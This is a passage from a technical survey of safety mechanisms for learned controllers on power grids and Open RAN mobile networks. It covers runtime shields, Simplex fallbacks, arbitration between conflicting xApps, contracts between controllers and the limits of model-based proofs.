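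Droop control has the smallest drawbacks of these for a grid, but it still performs worse than the learned controller. In tests by Damare and colleagues, it took 42% to 52% longer to bring the voltage to its target, and the remaining deviation was about four times as large.

Relays can act from the widest range of states because they are designed to protect equipment rather than maintain supply. An operator who relies on them as the fallback accepts outages as a normal result of a bad action by the learned controller.

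The recoverable set for redispatch depends on the time available. Under the competition rules and the 10 MW ramp limit from the earlier example, a generator can shift up to 30 MW to relieve an overload before the line trips. If an operator takes over and needs five minutes to decide, the maximum shift falls to 20 MW. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing backup designs for guaranteeing recovery without a deadline, and proposes backup controllers that recover within a set time.

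For a radio slice, the recoverable set can be defined by a limit on queue size. Suppose the default configuration gives an emergency slice 10 Mbit/s, and data may wait at most 100 milliseconds. The default meets this limit if at most 1 Mbit is already waiting when the module switches and data then arrives at no more than 10 Mbit/s. If a disaster raises arrivals to 12 Mbit/s, the queue grows no matter how early the module switches, so the default cannot serve as the fallback in that case.

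### Why doing nothing can be unsafe

A fallback that does nothing or keeps the last setting requires no computation, but it can become unsafe when grid conditions change. Malik's transmission-grid shield uses this kind of fallback, replacing a vetoed action with no action. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 60 MW from a solar plant and 35 MW from a battery. The total of 95 MW is safe when the controller computes the battery's setting. If solar output then rises to 80 MW and the battery keeps that setting, the line carries 115 MW, which exceeds its limit.

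If g(s, a) ≤ 0 means that action a satisfies the limits in state s, the condition for holding an earlier action is

g(s_now, a_held) ≤ 0

A held action must leave the system in a state from which it can recover at the next step, and a proof that g(s_then, a_held) ≤ 0 when the controller chose the action does not guarantee this. A passive setting is not necessarily safe either. Switching the battery off would solve the problem here, but it could cause a blackout in the isolated village described earlier.

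### A check that misses its deadline

Delays matter most when the safety check takes longer than the time available. Suppose an xApp must set the slice allocation every 100 milliseconds, but its check takes 130 milliseconds. A check that starts at time 0 is still running when the allocation is due at 100 milliseconds. The approval arrives at 130 milliseconds but applies to the traffic at time 0, and that traffic data is 200 milliseconds old when the next allocation is due. If the module checks every proposal in turn, the delay grows by 30 milliseconds each time, and the tenth result is 300 milliseconds late.

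Executing the unchecked proposal at 100 milliseconds would lose the guarantee. Keeping the previous allocation may also miss the delay target. In the earlier slicing example, 20 blocks carried 10 Mbit/s. If traffic has risen from 9 to 12 Mbit/s since that allocation, a packet arriving at the end of one period waits 20 milliseconds, and the target is 10. A fallback allocation of 30 blocks carries 15 Mbit/s and meets the target if the queue starts empty.

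Testing these two allocations takes one multiplication each, so the module can choose between them as soon as the measurements arrive, while the full check is still running. The module then needs a timer, as in Sha's sorting example, where a simple verified program takes over if a faster unverified one is late or wrong. The timer must leave enough time for the fallback. If the deadline is 100 milliseconds and sending the allocation takes 15, the timer must go off at 85. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that use a stored safe profile after a timeout. Such a profile needs the same test against the current state.

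This keeps the slice within its target, but the learned controller never acts because its check always misses the deadline. The engineers could lengthen the period to 150 milliseconds or simplify the check. They could also start the check at time 0 for the allocation that takes effect at 200 milliseconds, testing it against all the traffic that could arrive by then. If arrivals can grow by 2 Mbit/s every 100 milliseconds, that allocation must cover 16 Mbit/s when it starts and more before the next one replaces it, so the learned controller would have to reserve more blocks than the current traffic needs.

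### Checking recovery at run time

Computing R in advance is hard for a large system. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of states proved safe for the fallback and extends it with further proofs when the system needs them. Model predictive shielding avoids computing the whole set. Before each action, it simulates the learned action for one step and then the fallback, also called the backup policy, for up to N steps. If the simulation stays within the limits and reaches a small set of states in which the fallback is known to be safe forever, the learned action may go ahead. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The village microgrid's recovery shield works similarly, with "start the generators" as the fallback.

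The guarantee follows from the same induction, but its basic form requires an exact, deterministic model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) replaces that model with a Gaussian process learned from data. The Gaussian process predicts each future state with an uncertainty, and the shield requires the whole range of likely states to stay within the limits and end in the known safe set.

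With a tolerated risk of 0.0001 per step, the range extends 3.72 standard deviations from the prediction, compared with two in the antenna-tilt example. The risks add up over time, so the guarantee falls to 90% over 1,000 steps, which a controller acting every 100 milliseconds completes in 100 seconds.

The proof also assumes that the system starts in the known safe set, that its behaviour changes smoothly, that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that its predictions are roughly normally distributed. The largest assumption is that engineers already have a linear backup policy and a set of states in which that policy is safe under every disturbance. They would normally need a model of the system to find these, so the method does not suit a system about which nothing is known.

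Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and steering around obstacles, with five runs each. None of the tasks involved a power grid or a mobile network. By the end of training, the shielded controller had no safety violations on any task, although some occurred early on, before the learned model was accurate. The shield sometimes reduced performance a lot. In one pole-balancing task, the shielded controller received an average reward of 30.7, while an unshielded Lagrangian controller received 171 but was safe in only 81% of cases. On a simulated hopping robot, the backup policy kept the robot upright, but its known safe set was so small that the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never acted.

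Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, switches a distribution grid from the learned controller to a conventional optimiser when the controller's estimate of its own uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This trigger can detect unfamiliar situations, but it does not show that the optimiser can still recover the grid. The optimiser relies on a grid model, which may also be wrong if ageing cables caused the unfamiliar readings, as in one of Zhang's examples.

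### Returning to the learned controller

In the traditional Simplex architecture, the fallback keeps control permanently after a switch, as Phan and colleagues note. This is safe but wasteful if the cause was brief, such as a passing cloud. Returning control to the learned controller as soon as the switching condition no longer applies can cause repeated switching. If the module switches to the fallback at a voltage of 1.039 and returns just below it, the learned controller may push the voltage straight back up, triggering another switch, and this can happen many times a minute. Such switching wears out equipment and can prevent the voltage from settling, even if each controller would settle it alone.

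The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning than for leaving. The module could return control only after the voltage has stayed below 1.030 for a minute. Phan and colleagues propose simulating the learned controller for some steps and returning control only if no new switch would occur. Damare and colleagues require the present margin to last at least m control periods at its current rate of change:

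h(x) ≥ m · η · |dh/dt|

where η is the length of a period. They also require the state to be far enough from the edge of the permitted range. With m = 2, control returned after 7 or 8 steps on average, and with m = 4 after 16 to 19, which is still under a tenth of a second.

They used this time to retrain the learned controller. With m = 3 or 4, it no longer failed on any of the manipulated inputs they had found, but they had retrained it on those same inputs, so this is little evidence of how it would handle new ones. The Simplex guarantee doesn't depend on the retraining, because it holds for any learned controller.

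Both designs return control to the learned controller automatically, which is reasonable if the system only came close to a limit. After repeated timeouts, contradictory sensor readings or the loss of a line, a person should authorise the return, because the assumptions behind the switching condition may then be false. The upgrade procedure of Sha and colleagues can help prepare that decision. The controller runs in parallel while the system monitors its output without using it, and it takes control only once the output has settled.

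An operator could also require authorisation after, say, three switches in an hour. The fallback then has to last until someone responds. A battery supplying 100 kW with 50 kWh left lasts half an hour, so a site with nobody on duty overnight needs a second fallback.

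## Several controllers on one network

The guarantees described so far cover one controller and assume that either nothing else acts on the network or the model accounts for everything that does. Real networks have many controllers, often from different suppliers, and two controllers that are each safe on their own can make the network unsafe when they run together.

Take the single-bus inverter again, with kx = 1.5. On its own it is stable, with an error factor of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Then a second owner connects an identical inverter to the same bus. Both measure the same error e, and each corrects it as if it were alone:

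e_next = (1 − 1.5 − 1.5)e = −2e

| | Start | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inverter | 2% | −1% | 0.5% | −0.25% |
| Two inverters | 2% | −4% | 8% | −16% |

The bus is stable only if the kx values of all its inverters add up to less than 2. If the two inverters took turns instead, each using a fresh measurement, the error would halve at every step, so a test in which they happened to alternate would miss the problem.

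Shields can fail in the same way. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 80 MW, and two batteries are each about to send another 15 MW over it. Each battery's shield simulates only its own battery, predicts 95 MW and allows the transfer. The line then carries 110 MW. The shield theorem does not apply here because neither shield's model includes the other battery.

### Conflicts between xApps

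The O-RAN Alliance, the consortium that specifies Open RAN, distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts between applications. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro et al., 2024) defines them by what the applications control and what the operator can observe. The first two examples below come from that paper, and the example of an implicit conflict is hypothetical.

| Conflict | What the applications do | Example |
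|---|---|---|
| Direct | Set the same parameter | One xApp gives a slice more resource blocks to raise data rates, and another takes them away to save energy |
| Indirect | Set different parameters with an observable effect on each other or on the same performance measure | One xApp moves phones to a neighbouring cell, and another switches that cell off |
| Implicit | Set different parameters whose connection nobody can observe | One xApp raises data rates in one cell, and the extra traffic fills a cable that a second cell also uses, so another xApp misses its delay target there; the RIC gets no measurements from the cable |

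Indirect and implicit conflicts differ only in what the operator knows. Measuring the traffic on the cable would turn the implicit conflict into an indirect one.

In a direct conflict, the two xApps keep overwriting each other's setting. When Brach del Prever and colleagues ran a throughput xApp and an energy-saving xApp together, the number of allocated blocks swung between high and low. Users got lower data rates than with the throughput xApp alone, and the network used more blocks than with the energy-saving xApp alone.

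Brach del Prever and colleagues consider it wasteful for an operator never to run both xApps at once, because the two may agree much of the time. For example, a throughput xApp also needs few blocks when demand is low.

### Measuring conflicts before deployment

PACIFISTA, a framework from Northeastern University and Deutsche Telekom, estimates conflicts between applications before an operator installs them. It first runs each application alone in a test environment, under several combinations of traffic, movement and radio conditions, and records how often the application chose each setting and how the network performed. It then builds a graph that connects applications to the parameters they set, and parameters to the performance measures they affect. Two applications that set the same parameter conflict directly. If they set different parameters that affect the same performance measure,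 the conflict is indirect or implicit.

To judge how severe a conflict is, PACIFISTA compares the recorded distributions. With F(x) as the share of recorded values at or below x, and L as the length of the range of values, it computes two distances:

K-S = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

INT = √( (1/L) ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx )

If xApp A always assigns 10 of 50 blocks, B always 12 and C always 40, the K-S distance from A is 1 for both B and C, because the distributions do not overlap. With L = 50, the INT distance is √(2/50) = 0.2 between A and B and √(30/50) ≈ 0.77 between A and C. K-S is therefore good for detecting whether two xApps differ, and INT for measuring how much.

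The operator chooses which performance measures count and sets a tolerance between 0 and 1. PACIFISTA then goes through the applications in order of priority and installs each one only if its severity score with every application already chosen is within the tolerance.

The team tested this on an emulated base station with six phones. Five simple xApps drew a new random allocation every 250 milliseconds, each around its own average. The broadband slice lost 16.4% of its throughput when two xApps with similar averages conflicted, and 31.8% when the two least similar ones did. (The paper's introduction puts the loss at about 50% for what seems to be the same pair.) With a tolerance of 0.25, PACIFISTA would have allowed the first pair and rejected the second. All the measured losses come from these random xApps. The team also profiled three learned xApps that shared a goal and found mostly small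 conflicts. *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) continues this analysis of learned xApps for slicing and scheduling.

The published table gives a severity of 0 for two of the random xApps, which would mean that they performed identically, but it also gives them very different distances from a third xApp. The 0 looks like an error, and software that relied on that score would let the two run together at any tolerance.

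A more basic limit is that the severity score measures how much two applications differ, not whether they are dangerous together. The two inverters on one bus are identical, so their profiles would match and their severity score would be 0, although together they make the voltage diverge. PACIFISTA can also profile a group of applications as if it were one, which would expose the problem. But ten applications form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and the operator would have to test each group under every condition of interest.

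### An arbiter for xApps

Profiling happens before deployment, so an operator still needs a way to settle conflicts at run time. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Open RAN specifications reserve a conflict mitigation function inside the near-real-time RIC and outline how it fits into the architecture. The specifications leave open which limits must always hold, whose targets give way first, what the base station should do if the function runs out of time, and what feedback the xApps should get.

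xTRUCE fills these gaps with an arbiter, a program between the xApps and the base stations. An xApp can no longer change a setting itself. It submits a structured proposal, which lists the performance measures it is responsible for, the value it wants for each, and whether that target is hard or soft. A gateway discards proposals that are malformed, expired or outside the xApp's authority. The arbiter makes no assumption about the quality of the rest. They may be impossible, contradictory or invented, which is a particular risk when a language model writes them.

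Every action has to satisfy two sets of constraints:

H = (actions within the physical limits) ∩ (actions within the operator's rules)

The physical limits include a cell's maximum transmit power and its number of resource blocks. The operator's rules include a minimum data rate for protected users and a maximum change in each setting from one step to the next. No proposal can relax these limits or rules. The xApps' targets are not part of H, and they are relaxed when they can't all be met at once.

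The arbiter decides how they give way in two stages. In the first, it calculates by how much each hard target would be missed, written ξ, and adds up the squares within each priority class ℓ:

V_ℓ = Σ β ξ²

where β is a weight that the operator sets. It minimises V₁ first, then V₂ without letting V₁ rise, and so on. Xia and colleagues prove that no action in H can improve the result for one class without making it worse for a higher one.

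Suppose a cell can deliver 10 Mbit/s, and the operator guarantees a protected user at least 2. One xApp sets a target of 3 Mbit/s for this user, with first priority. Other xApps set targets of 5 and 6 Mbit/s for two ordinary users, with second priority. The targets add up to 14. The first stage gives the protected user 3, which leaves 7 for the other two, 4 less than their combined targets. Because the shortfalls are squared, the best choice is to split the 4 equally, so these users get 3 and 4. If all three targets had the same priority, an equal split of the shortfall would leave the protected user with about 1.7. The operator's guarantee would raise this to 2, and the three users would get 2, 3.5 and 4.5.

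If several actions are equally good by this measure, the second stage picks the one that comes closest to the soft targets while changing the settings as little as possible.

The arbiter then returns a conflict certificate to the xApps and the operator. The certificate shows how far each hard target was missed and which limits prevented the targets from being met. It also gives a number for each limit, indicating how much the result would improve if that limit were slightly looser. These numbers are exact only if the optimisation problem is convex and meets some further conditions, as it does in the paper's case study. Otherwise they are rough guidance.

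The calculation can take too long, so the arbiter prepares a simpler action at the start of each step. If the deadline passes, it repeats the previous action, but only after checking that this action still satisfies H in the current state. If it doesn't, the arbiter uses a conservative baseline action computed for that state. (When cells are due to be switched on or off, it can also use a verified first-stage result.)

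### What the xTRUCE tests found

Xia and colleagues simulated four cells with 20 users, three of whom were guaranteed a rate of 2 Mbit/s. Four xApps generated proposals about service quality, energy, interference and load, which the researchers corrupted to varying degrees. They compared xTRUCE with a scheme that executes the most demanding targets directly and one that also clips the resulting actions to the physical limits.

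| Scheme | Steps that broke a physical limit | Steps that broke the guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 85–99% | 30–86% |
| Clipping | 0% | 65–92% |
| xTRUCE | 0% | 0% |

Clipping produced actions the equipment could carry out, but they often cut off the service the operator had promised. Neither comparison scheme is meant to enforce that promise, however, so the zeros for xTRUCE follow mostly from its design.

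In another test, the priority order helped only slightly. As ordinary users' targets rose to 24 Mbit/s, the shortfall on the protected users' 3 Mbit/s target stayed near zero with xTRUCE and grew to about 0.1 Mbit/s with a version that had equal priorities.

The team also connected two commercial language models as xApps and gave them impossible starting targets. The model for service quality started with a target of 20 Mbit/s, and the model for energy started with a limit of 50 watts. Both could revise their targets over 16 rounds.

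| Feedback to the xApp | Rounds with the rate target unmet | Rounds with the energy target unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict certificate | 24% | 29% |
| Only whether the target was met | 79% | 82% |
| None | 99% | 96% |

All three modes used the same arbiter, so these figures measure the value of the certificate, not the safety of the network. An xApp in this test succeeds largely by requesting less, and the certificate gave the models the size of the reduction needed. The first target was feasible after one round and the second within three.

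Arbitration takes longer on larger networks. In simulations with one to six cells, the median time was between 19 and 98 milliseconds, well within the one-second step. But the arbiter executed a complete result in 100% of steps with five users and 71% with 30.

The over-the-air tests used one indoor cell with four 5G devices and a step of 100 milliseconds. Proposals were again corrupted, and every action satisfied the modelled limits. Arbitration took a median of 13.3 milliseconds, but 58 of 540 calls missed the deadline, and another 33 finished in time without a verified result. The arbiter therefore used one of its simpler actions in 17% of steps. The tests covered the allocation of resource blocks but not transmit power, because the test equipment's interface could not carry power commands.

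The safety guarantee holds for the limits as modelled. In the over-the-air tests, the arbiter converted rates into blocks using one measurement made in advance. If that measurement was 0.1 Mbit/s per block, a guaranteed 0.5 Mbit/s needs five blocks. If the signal then weakens and each block carries only 0.06 Mbit/s, the user's five blocks deliver 0.3 Mbit/s, but the check still passes.

The guarantee also assumes that H always contains at least one action. The team left out simulated networks in which the guaranteed rates were physically unreachable, but a real operator can't exclude such cases. The operator's own rules can also conflict. Suppose a protected user gets its guaranteed 2 Mbit/s from 30% of a cell's spectrum at full power, and an obstacle halves the rate. The user now needs 60%, but in the simulation a share may change by only 25 percentage points per step. At 55% the user gets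 1.8 Mbit/s, so no action satisfies both the rate guarantee and the step limit. An operator would have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

Finally, xTRUCE covers only xApps that act on the same operator's instructions. An rApp that switches off a cell is outside its scope.

### Several operators on one power grid

A mobile operator owns its RIC and can require every xApp to go through an arbiter. Neighbouring power grids often belong to different companies, so one operator may not be able to require this of the next, even though switching in one grid can change the power flows in another. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW carries 80 MW, of which 30 MW comes from a neighbouring grid. If the neighbour's learned controller splits a busbar and the flow from there rises to 55 MW, the line will carry 105 MW without any action by its own operator.

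RAND, an American research organisation, ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, increasing the number of operators with AI. The grid performed well "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold", and then overall performance slipped. The researchers attribute the decline to operators with AI choosing from a much wider range of actions. Operators without AI could not make sense of their neighbours' unexpected moves and struggled to respond as the grid's performance began to fluctuate.

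This result fits the theory, since any plan that includes a neighbour relies on a model of what the neighbour will do. RAND's summary doesn't give the size of the decline or the share of operators at which it began, so it is evidence of a possible mechanism but can't be used to set a planning threshold. In this explanation, the mixture of operators with and without AI also contributes to the decline. Performance might recover once every operator has AI, or the AI systems might start to conflict with one another.

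### Contracts between controllers

Controllers without a common arbiter can still be safe together if each stays within a limit that the designers of the others can rely on. Two inverters on one bus are safe if each keeps kx below 1, regardless of who built them, and they don't need to communicate at run time. A third inverter would lower the limit to 2/3 for all three, so someone has to keep track of which inverters are connected.

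The same idea works for shields. A central shield for the two batteries would permit any additions a₁ and a₂ with

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 20 MW

but it would have to see both proposals before either battery could act. A factored shield instead gives each controller its own list of permitted actions. If battery 1 may add up to A and battery 2 up to B, both may do so at once, so A + B must not exceed 20.

The simplest factored shield permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other controllers do. If each battery can deliver 20 MW, neither may add any power, because the other might already be using all the spare capacity. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates how restrictive this is with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. The factored shields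 permit only (0, 0), even if (1, 0) would be best for both agents.

A contract between controllers recovers part of what is lost. If battery 2 is guaranteed to add at most 5 MW, and its own shield enforces this limit, battery 1 may add up to 15 MW. Shields built from such guarantees are called compositional. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) puts the guarantees in an order, and each controller may rely only on earlier ones. Its main example is a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, which don't need to communicate while driving.

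Some tasks need promises in both directions. One xApp might hand phones only to cells that will stay on, while another switches off only cells that will receive no phones. Such circular promises are risky. If each controller has to keep its limit only as long as the other does, both can break their limits at once without violating the contract. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole contract together. The promises must jointly imply the overall safety requirement. In every state the system can reach, each controller must also have at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions must lead to a state in which this is still true. This is the backward computation of a safe set, with a separate list of permitted actions for each controller, and the same induction proves that it works.

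The tests of contract shields covered six simulated tasks, including trains and warehouse robots but no power grids or mobile networks. For three of the tasks, no ordinary factored shield could meet the chosen requirement. In one of these, two agents hold doors open for a third, which must always have a way back. A cautious shield lets the third agent through only if a contract guarantees that the doors will stay open. Where ordinary factored shields did exist, contract shields earned higher rewards and came close to the results of a central shield.

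Good contracts have to be found by search, which in the largest tasks considered up to 12,001 candidates and certified up to 390 of them. The method also requires a finite model of the whole system, and it doesn't yet handle probabilities. Its proof holds only if contracts stay fixed until a task restarts, but a power grid never restarts in normal operation.

### A central arbiter or local contracts

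Local contracts are the only option for decisions that must be made in under 10 milliseconds, which Barker and colleagues consider too fast for a central RIC. The xTRUCE arbiter took a median of more than 10 milliseconds for a single cell. An inverter without a real-time connection can't use an arbiter either, but a slice controller that acts every 250 milliseconds can, at least on a small network. On a large network, the number of possible combinations becomes the obstacle, and Brach del Prever and colleagues consider a single algorithm for thousands of radio components unworkable. An arbiter has an easier task because the xApps have already narrowed the options, but its computing time also grew quickly in the tests.

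A central arbiter is a single point of failure. If it stops, all xApps lose control at once, and a fault in its program can affect every cell. The base stations therefore need a local fallback that works without it. Contracts have no central component that can fail at run time, but each controller's guarantee depends on the other controllers meeting their contracts. If each of 20 controllers meets its contract on 99.9% of days, and their faults are independent, all 20 meet their contracts on only about 98% of days. For example, if battery 2 violates its contract by adding 20 MW instead of 5, battery 1 can overload the line even while complying with its own shield.

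When controllers come from several suppliers, an arbiter has a clear advantage over a contract. Each supplier only has to follow the proposal format, and the operator doesn't have to trust or inspect the supplier's policy. A contract requires someone to model the whole network, choose the promises and verify the shield that enforces each one. Suppliers may be unwilling to share the information needed for this. Separate grid companies, though, may find it easier to agree on a contract about the flow across their border than on a common arbiter with power over both grids.

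Operators can combine the two by letting a central system set the limits slowly and local shields enforce them quickly. For the two batteries, the central system could divide the 20 MW of spare capacity every five minutes, and each battery could act many times a second within its share. The order of the steps matters when the shares change. Suppose battery 1 has 15 MW and battery 2 has 5 MW, and the central system has to swap the shares. If it sends both messages at once and the one to battery 1 arrives late, both batteries may add 15 MW for a while, which would bring the line to 110 MW. The central system therefore has to lower battery 1's share first, wait until the battery confirms that it has reduced its output, and then raise battery 2's share.

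## When the model or the data are wrong

Every guarantee described so far is about a model, and researchers disagree about how useful such guarantees are on a real grid.

### Proof and testing

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for a power grid. His main objection to testing is that it covers only a tiny share of possible situations. A controller might pass tests for equipment failures in many kinds of weather and still fail when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. Fixing a controller after a failed test can also create new faults. For instance, a rule that stops it from shutting down a power plant at high demand could block a necessary emergency shutdown. Dalrymple wants engineers to write the requirement and the grid's physical constraints as equations, an AI system to produce a controller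 and a proof that it meets the requirement, and a separate program to check the proof before anyone uses the controller. He has a stake in the question because he directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that funds work on such proofs.

Researchers who build such proofs reply that the proofs depend on an accurate model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the system out of it. Heck and colleagues describe a shield's decisions as safe "within the assumed model". Dalrymple accepts that his proofs hold only while real conditions match the model, and he wants operators to monitor continuously whether they do.

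So the two sides agree on what a proof establishes. What remains open is how often reality departs from the model:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure while the model holds) + P(the model does not hold)

Suppose a proof limits the risk of failure while the model's assumptions hold to 1 in 10,000 per year, a figure Dalrymple takes from nuclear safety, and the grid leaves those assumptions in one year out of 50. The bound on the yearly risk is then 2.01%, almost all of it from the years when the assumptions fail. Only observation of the grid can reduce that part of the bound, because a proof about the controller doesn't affect how often the assumptions fail. By the rule of three, it would take 150 years without a departure to support the figure of one in 50.

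Testing the model is still easier than testing the controller. Every measurement on every line tests a prediction, most wrong predictions harm nobody, and the evidence about the model remains valid when engineers retrain the policy.

Engineers can also prove that a controller meets the wrong requirement. One of Dalrymple's examples is a requirement that voltage never drop below some level. In the Iberian blackout the voltage rose too high, so a controller proven to meet that requirement could have made things worse.

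### Wrong parameters and the price of a margin

Suppose a shield predicts a line loading of 0.98, but the prediction can be 3% too low because the grid database contains a slightly wrong value for the line's impedance. The true loading may be 0.98 × 1.03 ≈ 1.01, an overload that the shield has approved. If e is the largest relative error, the check has to be

predicted ρ ≤ 1/(1 + e)

For an error of 3%, the threshold is 0.971. If the measurements can also be 2% too low and the flow can grow by 2% before the next action, the threshold falls to 1/(1.03 × 1.02 × 1.02) ≈ 0.933.

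Engineers also need to know whether 3% is the largest error or a typical one. If it is the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, a line with a predicted loading of 0.971 has a 16% chance of being overloaded. Lowering the threshold to about 0.915 cuts that chance to 0.1%.

These margins cost money. The three parallel lines from the N-1 example can carry 200 MW if the model is exact, 194 MW with a threshold of 0.971, and 183 MW with one of 0.915. If the limit restricts the transfer for 1,000 hours a year, and replacing the lost power costs an extra €50 per MWh, the smaller margin costs about €290,000 a year and the larger one €850,000. Dalrymple points out that grid operators already pay for caution by keeping fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is plentiful, because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout. Balancing the British grid costs more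 than £3 billion a year, though only part of that sum pays for safety margins.

Too large a margin can also be unsafe, because a lower threshold makes it more likely that no action satisfies the shield, as in the example of Malik's veto.

### What a margin cannot cover

A margin can cover a known error in a quantity that the model predicts, but not an effect that the model leaves out. The DC approximation used in some of the verification experiments treats voltages as constant, so a proof based on it would still hold in the model while the real grid's voltage collapsed. A simulation in five-minute steps also can't represent a voltage collapse if the whole cascade takes 24 seconds.

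Weather and demand cause a different problem, because engineers often take the worst case from historical records. If n years of records are a fair sample and years don't influence each other, the chance that next year brings a new extreme is

1/(n + 1)

The chance that the next year will bring a more extreme value than any in the record is 50% with one year of data and still 9% with ten. A trend towards hotter summers or higher demand raises that chance further. The village microgrid's recovery shield, for example, assumes that demand will never rise faster than it did in the record.

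Measurements can also be wrong, but operators can catch many sensor faults by comparing physically related readings. If meters at a substation show 60 and 40 MW arriving and 85 MW leaving, the readings are off by about 15 MW in total, because a substation stores no energy. This test only finds readings that contradict each other, so an attacker who falsifies several of them consistently could pass it. Operators therefore also need some measurements that reach the control room by a separate route.

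### Safe sets for an uncertain model

One remedy is to include the error in the model and let the opponent in the backward computation choose it. The next state becomes

s′ = f(s, a) + w, with |w| ≤ w_max

where f is the model's prediction and w the disturbance. A state stays in the safe set only if some action keeps the system there for every permitted w. Uncertain measurements get similar treatment: the shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state that could have produced the readings.

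In the original model of the base station with the slow diesel generator, the battery drains by at most one unit per step. The table shows how the reserve grows when the engineers trust the model or the charge sensor less.

| Largest drain per step | Largest sensor error | Lowest reading at which the controller may wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | None | 3 |
| 1 unit | 1 unit | 4 |
| 2 units | None | 6 |
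| 2 units | 1 unit | 7 |

If the drain can be two units per step, the battery needs four units to cover the generator's start, and each step of waiting may use two more. With a battery that holds only five, the controller would have to start the generator at once in every blackout. The proof still holds, provided that no disturbance exceeds w_max.

Shields for uncertain transition probabilities, described earlier, are less strict because they plan for the worst probability in a confidence interval instead of the worst possible event. They assume that the probability doesn't change after the data are collected. With an interval of 0.05 to 0.18 for the battery's drain probability, the risk of waiting once at two units was at most 0.0055. If a heatwave raises the drain probability to 0.3, the risk becomes 0.3³ = 0.027, about five times that bound, and the change can't be detected from the old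 data.

### Safe sets certified on separate data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, learn the safe set itself from recorded transitions. They look for a set of states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For each state s and action a, they compute a cautious estimate of the probability of staying safe:

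ℓ(s, a) = θ̂ · φ(s, a) − β · σ(s, a)

Here φ is a list of known features of the state and action, θ̂ contains weights fitted to the data, and σ is large where data are scarce. If the fitted probability is 0.99 and the deduction is 0.03, the estimate is 0.96. With ε = 0.05, the action is allowed. The deduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so with a ninth of the data it would be about 0.09, and the action would not be allowed.

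A search through many candidate sets tends to find one that looks safe by luck. If 20 unsafe sets each had an independent 5% chance of passing a check, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore build the candidate from one dataset and test it once on another. They prove that the probability of certifying an unsafe set is then at most 1 − η, where η is a confidence level engineers choose.

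The second dataset has to be independent. Splitting one log in two isn't enough, because the learner's earlier experience influenced all of it. The team proposes separate runs that start from fresh resets and follow a fixed policy, with new data for every later certification. An operator can't reset a national grid, so it would probably collect these runs on a digital twin, and the certificate would then apply to the twin rather than the grid itself.

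The experiments used a toy problem in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Without the shield, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the limits throughout, and with it all 30 did. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one learning algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for another, because the shield blocked some of the speed the car needed. Thirty safe runs out of 30 are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The experiments also set the deduction with a tuning parameter instead of the value the theorem requires, so they show that the shield is useful but do not test the certificate.

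Engineers must still supply the features and a first safe set, and the true transition probabilities must be a weighted sum of those features. The five other approaches that Hashimoto and colleagues compare with theirs also need something in advance, such as a recovery policy or part of a model. The size of the state space is another obstacle. The car has two state variables, which the team divided into 6,000 grid points, but ten variables with 30 values each would give about 6 × 10¹⁴ points.

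### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these methods leave some conditions uncovered, so the control loop needs a monitor that detects when the system enters them. The simplest monitor checks each input against the range in the proof, but it misses unusual combinations such as Dalrymple's heatwave under clouds. Suppose temperature and solar output usually rise together, with a correlation of r = 0.9, and let x and y be their deviations from average in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance d takes the correlation into account:

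d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²)/(1 − r²)

A hot day with strong sun (x = 2, y = 2) has d ≈ 2.1. An equally hot day with little sun (x = 2, y = −2) has d ≈ 8.9, although each value is familiar on its own.

A monitor can also compare each prediction with the next measurement. If the model's error is supposed to stay below 3%, a single larger error refutes the model. If 3% is instead the standard deviation of the error, large errors will sometimes occur by chance. An alarm set at four standard deviations would go off by mistake in about 6 of 100,000 checks. On a grid with 186 lines, each checked every five minutes, that is more than three false alarms a day, and staff may start to ignore them.

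Neither kind of monitor measures danger. Both can flag a harmless state because it is unfamiliar, and both can miss a dangerous state that looks familiar because the inputs omit the quantity that makes it dangerous.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 combined several of these problems. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), which summarises the official investigation, lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections among the causes, and names no learned controller. The equipment that failed to hold the voltage followed fixed rules or had to be switched manually.

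In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage began to oscillate across the European grid. Operators reduced exports to France and changed the operating mode of the direct-current link between the two countries. According to ENTSO-E, these measures damped the oscillations. But EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, estimated that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and judged the measures relatively ineffective.

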